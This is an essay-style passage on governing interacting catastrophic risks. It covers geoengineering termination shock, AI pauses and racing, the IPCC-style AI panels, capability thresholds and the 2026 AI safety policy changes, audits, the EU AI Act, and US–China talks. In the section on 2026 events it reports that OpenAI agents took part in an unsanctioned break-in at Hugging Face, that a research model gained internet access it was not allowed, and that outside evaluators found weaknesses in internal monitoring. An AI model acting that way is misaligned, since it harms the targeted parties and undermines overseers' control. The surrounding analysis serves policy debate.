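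*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* describes a debate over how serious termination shock would be and whether people could manage it. For example, several countries could keep spare equipment so that no single disaster would disable all of it. They could also limit how much warming they offset, so that less would return if they stopped. Tang and Kemp find that the direct ecological effects don't seem capable of causing a global catastrophe, but they think governments would have to manage the injections almost perfectly for decades. They leave open whether this would be better or worse than the warming.

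### Pausing AI

Critics of an AI pause say that it too could do more harm than good. Their simplest objection is that people would lose the benefits of AI for as long as the pause lasted. If AI would have led to a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, a two-year pause would lead to two million more deaths. Supporters can reply that such a cure is uncertain and that developers could continue to offer existing medical tools. McAleese's calculation also supports waiting if safety research makes steady progress.

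Rivals are a harder problem. Suppose a careful developer would have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of self-improving AI if it were the first to build it, while a careless rival would have a 15 per cent chance. If the careful developer has a 70 per cent chance of being first and the rival has a 30 per cent chance, the overall risk is (0.7 × 5 per cent) + (0.3 × 15 per cent), or 8 per cent.

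Now suppose the careful developer pauses alone and uses the time to reduce its own risk to 2 per cent, but its chance of finishing first falls to 40 per cent. The overall risk rises to 9.8 per cent. The pause would have reduced the overall risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first had stayed below about 46 per cent. If both developers had paused, kept their original chances of finishing first and reduced their risks to 2 and 6 per cent, the overall risk would have been 3.2 per cent.

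The argument is therefore much stronger against a unilateral pause than against an agreement. It is also convenient for AI companies, because each can describe itself as the careful one. A government should ask for evidence that the rival is close behind and less careful.

Pausing AI development might also create something like termination shock. If developers stopped training larger models but manufacturers kept making chips, ending the pause could bring several years of progress at once. However, a pause can end gradually, unlike the cooling from reflective particles, which fall out of the air once geoengineering stops. An agreement could also limit chips as well as training.

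Cremer and Kemp dispute the common assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. The precedent is encouraging but limited, since weather control never seemed likely to bring profits or military advantages on the scale that many people expect from AI.

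### The charge against existential risk research

Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has become a source of response risk. They mainly criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which holds that technology should take people beyond their present biological limits, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. They consider this the field's most influential approach and think most people would reject it.

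Cremer and Kemp's strongest evidence is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it survived for a billion years in peace but never reached technological maturity. Permanently renouncing a dangerous technology can then count as a catastrophe. They think this explains why researchers have often preferred developing safe AI to delaying or stopping AI. Bostrom's alternative, differential technological development, requires people to know years in advance which inventions will be dangerous. Cremer and Kemp see no reason to think this is easier than a ban.

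They also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Nuclear weapons, for example, led the United States to give one person the authority to order a launch. They criticise Bostrom for discussing a worldwide surveillance system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. A ruler could adopt such a system in the name of safety and make it permanent, creating one of the outcomes the field wants to prevent.

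One reply is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories oppose extinction, and they recommend studying its probability separately from the value of different futures. Their objection is therefore strongest against estimates that combine extinction with the loss of a particular ideal future, and much weaker against an estimate of how many people a pandemic might kill.

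Another reply is that the field has changed since the paper first appeared in 2021. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares have since argued for a worldwide halt. These proposals make it harder to claim that people worried about existential risk ignore the option of stopping. But enforcing a halt could require intrusive monitoring, so Cremer and Kemp's preferred remedy could create the danger they fear most.

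Bostrom's defenders can also say that analysing an extreme measure is different from recommending it, and that he was describing what might be necessary if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation. This defence is only partial, because his paper listed surveillance among its policy implications, and a government might follow that recommendation while ignoring the condition he attached.

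Cremer and Kemp recommend that citizens' assemblies and a wider range of researchers judge proposed measures. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes and that voters are unlikely to accept risks that could kill them. But elected governments have passed sweeping emergency laws, including the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Future generations and people in other countries also have no vote, though they would bear much of the risk from geoengineering or uncontrolled AI.

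## Governing with thresholds, monitoring and agreements

Triggers lose most of their advantage if they fail one time in three, and how often they fail depends on the institutions behind them. Those institutions have to establish the facts, set the threshold, take responsibility for what happens when a company or country crosses it, and notice when one risk is changing another. Climate policy and bank regulation have years of results to learn from, whereas the first serious test for AI came in 2026.

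### Agreeing on what is known

Two UN agencies created the IPCC in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. AI now has two comparable efforts. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025.

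| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| **Speed** | A full assessment every five to seven years | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates between them | A preliminary report in July 2026 and a fuller one planned for 2027 |
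| **Who controls the text** | Scientists write it, and governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and the writers, with advisers whom governments nominate | The panel's 40 members |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments remove awkward material. In 2014, they cut figures that grouped emissions by countries' income from an IPCC summary, though not from the full report. But a government that has approved every sentence can't easily dispute the findings later. Members of the UN's AI panel serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel can publish faster than the IPCC, but governments can more easily ignore its findings.

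Speed matters more for AI. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. At one doubling every four months, complexity would grow eightfold between annual reports. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel acknowledges that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

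The panel's own rules make this harder, because it required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to its co-chair Maria Ressa, quoted in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This protects the panel's credibility, but there is no consensus on the most important question about AI as a meta-risk, which is whether AI progress can sustain itself. A panel that waits for agreement will describe the average outcome much better than the worst plausible one. It could publish disputed estimates separately and explain why they are disputed.

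Having two AI bodies is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so if the two agree, their agreement may reflect his judgement.

Shared knowledge doesn't guarantee that governments will act. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about a UN climate treaty two years later, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. The UN panel's role is scientific, and governments don't have to respond to its findings. More than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of guidelines already exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Most countries could not run such tests because they lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

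### Three kinds of threshold

A trigger needs a measurement, someone to check it and a consequence. The table compares the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, the extra capital that regulators require from systemically important banks, and the capability thresholds of AI developers.

| | Paris temperature goals | Bank capital surcharges | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they measure** | Long-term global warming | The harm a bank's failure would do to the financial system | What a model can do in dangerous fields, such as biology and hacking |
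| **Who checks** | Climate agencies, using public data | National supervisors, using the banks' figures | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| **What follows** | Nothing automatic | The bank must hold more capital | The developer applies the safeguards it has promised |

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. If warming passes these levels, no country has to do anything new, so the goals are not triggers in the strict sense. Countries are due to submit new plans every five years, and a committee helps those that fall behind but cannot punish them. The United States left the agreement in January 2026 without penalty.

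Even the date when warming crosses a threshold is hard to determine. In 2024 the world had its first calendar year above 1.5°C, but the temperature goals refer to long-term warming, which scientists usually average over 20 years. Suppose long-term warming reaches 1.5°C in 2030 and continues at 0.25°C a decade. A 20-year average centred on 2030 would not be complete until 2040, when warming would already have reached 1.75°C. Scientists can shorten the delay by adding forecasts to the observations, but then governments can dispute the forecasts.

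As warming has approached 1.5°C, many governments have started to treat that level as one to return to by 2100 after a temporary overshoot, rather than as a limit. Returning to it would be better than staying above it, but coral reefs could die during the overshoot. The Paris Agreement's temperature goals have probably still done some good. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Part of that fall is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries, and government targets helped to lower their prices.

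Bank surcharges are the closest existing model for a meta-risk threshold, because they depend on how much harm a bank's failure would do to others, not on how likely the bank is to fail. Supervisors compare large banks from around the world in five categories: size, links with other financial firms, activity across borders, complexity, and how easily other firms could replace the bank's services. For each measure:

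score = (bank's amount / total for all the banks) × 10,000

A bank with 3 per cent of the total on every measure scores 300, which brings a surcharge of 1.5 per cent. If it has $1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets, it needs an extra $15 billion of capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. If its capital falls short, the rules automatically limit its dividends and bonuses, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to act.

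Banks respond to the thresholds as well as to the risk. The surcharge rises from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent when a bank's score goes from 229 to 230, so a single point could increase the capital this bank must hold by $5 billion. Some banks shrink their activities at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, proposed using averages over the whole year instead.

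The scores can also miss the danger. In March 2023 American authorities decided that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank threatened the wider system, though the bank had never been on the international list. Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements, but that month customers withdrew their money so quickly that the Swiss government arranged the bank's sale to a rival.

AI developers set capability thresholds for their models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The "High" threshold is close to a test for a meta-risk, although OpenAI applies it to one model at a time and decides for itself whether a model has reached it.

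The Critical level for self-improvement shows how hard it is to set such a threshold early enough. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means four, the company would have made as much progress as 20 months of work at the 2024 pace before the second condition was met.

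### What happened to the AI thresholds in 2026

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

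Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now includes regular risk reports, external reviews and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

A pause by one careful developer alone can raise the overall risk, so the old pledge may have been unwise, but this was equally true when Anthropic made it. A company that can rewrite its own threshold will be most tempted to do so when the threshold is about to work against its interests, which is also when other people are relying on it.

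The next test came by accident in July 2026. During a security evaluation, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. The first public warning therefore came from Hugging Face, although OpenAI was running the evaluation.

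On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. It paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, reserving the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

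The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI delayed its work and restricted what most customers could do. Reaching the highest level in OpenAI's framework did not stop a release, though the framework requires only safeguards at that level, not a ban. The public then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, relying mostly on what the company tells them.

Later that month, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's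 internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down, for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and for international cooperation. Anthropic followed in October with a plan to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

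Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. This wait would slow self-improvement by a larger proportion the faster progress became. If each generation of models took 90 days to produce the next, adding 14 days would slow the cycle by about 13 per cent. If a generation took only 14 days, the wait would halve the speed. However fast the models became, there could be no more than about 26 generations a year. But the wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement, and it applies only to Anthropic.

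Amodei said that the six-week delay was not a response to any particular danger, so no trigger caused it. This may be encouraging, because Anthropic paused even after dropping its duty to do so, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes. The company began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $2 trillion, which soon fell to about $1.3 trillion, and shareholders may be less patient with the next delay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary, objects that Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible practice while racing to build superintelligence itself, which encourages others to race too.

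### Promises and legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to stop and when to start again. Others could hold them accountable in several ways, and the weakest is a public promise. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

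In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to check. Another weakness is that nobody supervises the auditors, whom the companies choose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. In 2002, after auditors had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, the United States created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but no such board exists for AI.

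Existing law may give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is investigating leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a charge of deception. That risk also gives companies a reason to promise less. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. The same suspicion could make it legally risky for rivals to agree to slow down, even if doing so would make everyone safer.

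The federal government has been reluctant to go further. An order in June set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, with a report due in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or independent organisations, measures against AI improving itself without human involvement, and risk assessments that cover models companies use only internally.

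Some states have turned the companies' frameworks into legal duties. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Since the developers write the frameworks, they still largely choose their own thresholds. California's legislators also dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits and instead asked developers to explain how they use outside assessors.

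A legal requirement to commission audits doesn't guarantee that they happen. New York City has required annual independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found published audits for only 18 of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. This makes the law very hard to enforce.

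### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers of these measures. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through products and services that use the models.

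The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

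Computing power is easy to measure before anyone uses a model, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would take only about a ninth as many in 2026. The newer model could then be well below the threshold. The Commission can lower the threshold or add individual models to the category, but it first has to find out that such models exist.

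The definition covers some effects on other risks. For example, an AI model that helped someone start an epidemic would harm public health. The Act's introductory text also mentions models that train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. These passages help interpret the Act but create no duties by themselves.

The Act is much weaker on harm that no single model causes. If a dozen companies' models each slightly reduced public trust, each company could truthfully report that its own contribution was small. If fear of falling behind in AI led two countries to war, the cause would be competition between states, and testing models would not detect it. The Act is also less clear about models that companies never sell, which may include the ones best at AI research. The Act therefore covers AI as a source of particular disasters better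 than it covers AI as a meta-risk.

### The agreement between the United States and China

A country's laws cannot bind a foreign rival. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting was due by November. The two governments announced the talks under different names, "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in Washington and "AI Dialogue" in Beijing, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

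In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected America and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He later said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from their talks includes this. In 2024 both governments did put on record a narrower agreement, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

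A warning channel is a modest measure, but it could be valuable. If AI agents from one country attacked the other's power grid, a quick call might prevent retaliation against a government that had not ordered the attack. But a government can only report what it knows, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents. The published statements don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The agreement also doesn't limit what either side may build, and Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

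### Watching the links between risks

In December 2026 three American security agencies issued a joint statement on the risk AI poses to cryptography. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now protecting communications and other digital systems. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat, but they urged banks, hospitals, energy suppliers and other industries to upgrade faster, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

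This is roughly how monitoring of a meta-risk should work. The people who knew about the AI told the people responsible for managing the other risk, who estimated the change and warned those in danger. But the statement sets no deadlines or technical requirements, and it depended on companies volunteering their findings.

When nobody has this job, each regulator may see only part of the danger. Before 2008, the insurer AIG sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. State regulators supervised its ordinary insurance business, and a federal agency specialising in savings banks supervised the whole group. None of them stopped AIG from promising far more than it could pay, and its rescue eventually involved commitments of about $182 billion. Stauffer and colleagues give the example of Fukushima in 2011, where an earthquake and a tsunami led to a nuclear accident. Poor communication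 among the regulators, the plant's operator and the government made it worse.

After the financial crisis, the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to monitor the whole financial system. The council could place a nonbank firm under stricter supervision if its failure would endanger others, and by 2014 it had done this to AIG and three other companies. By 2018 a court had overturned one of these decisions and the council had withdrawn the others, partly because some of the firms had become smaller or simpler. This was partly a success, since the threat of supervision gave firms a reason to become less dangerous. But no nonbank firms remained under this supervision, even though much lending had moved outside banks.

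Bodies that look across different kinds of disaster have done less. Britain has published a national risk register since 2008, with pandemics among the most serious risks. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and had paid too little attention to the connections between risks. The RAND assessment for the US government has a similar gap. In 2024 UN members asked the Secretary-General to develop procedures for emergency platforms, which would bring governments and agencies together after a global shock had begun to spread but would have no permanent staff to look for one beforehand.

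A weakness these bodies share is that they can describe a connection between risks without obliging anyone to act on it. Stauffer and colleagues recommend that the organisations responsible for different hazards analyse and plan for them together. They also suggest looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing, whatever started it.

### One authority or several

The best argument for a single authority is that some measures are worth paying for only if someone adds up all their benefits. Suppose a stockpile of protective masks costs $10 million a year. On average, it would prevent $6 million of harm a year from natural pandemics, $5 million from AI-assisted biological attacks and $3 million from wildfire smoke as the climate warms. If a different regulator handled each risk, all three would reject the stockpile, because none would count more than $6 million in benefits.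 A single authority would count all $14 million and buy the masks. It could also avoid counting the same catastrophe twice, and would have to consider the harm that a measure against one risk does by worsening another.

The United States tried a merger of this kind in 2003, when it combined 22 agencies, including the one that handles natural disasters, into the Department of Homeland Security. The new department concentrated on terrorism, and two years later Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the government's response and killed more than 1,200 people. Failed flood defences and poor communication also contributed, so one can't blame the merger alone. But in 2006 Congress gave the disaster agency back some of its independence.

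An authority for both AI and climate change would face a worse form of the same difficulty. AI can produce an emergency every month, while a melting ice sheet causes damage over centuries, so AI would probably take most of the staff and money. If the authority misjudged a risk, no other regulator could correct it. It would also need broad powers, which a government could abuse in the name of safety, as Cremer and Kemp fear.

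The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee could be a model for a compromise. The committee looks for dangers across the whole financial system, while other regulators supervise individual firms. When it makes a formal recommendation to them, they must follow it or publicly explain why not. In 2014, for example, it recommended a cap on the share of new mortgages that are very large compared with the borrower's income, and the regulators adopted the cap.

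A small office for meta-risks could work in the same way. It could publish paired estimates, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic with and without a certain AI capability, and the health and AI regulators would have until a fixed date to act or explain why they had not. The office would need a legal right to see AI companies' unpublished test results, because otherwise it could only estimate the effects of models the companies chose to describe. The deadline would also have to suit the risk. Three months is quick for a government, but if AI abilities double every four months, a regulator that took the full three months would be responding to a system that was already out of date.
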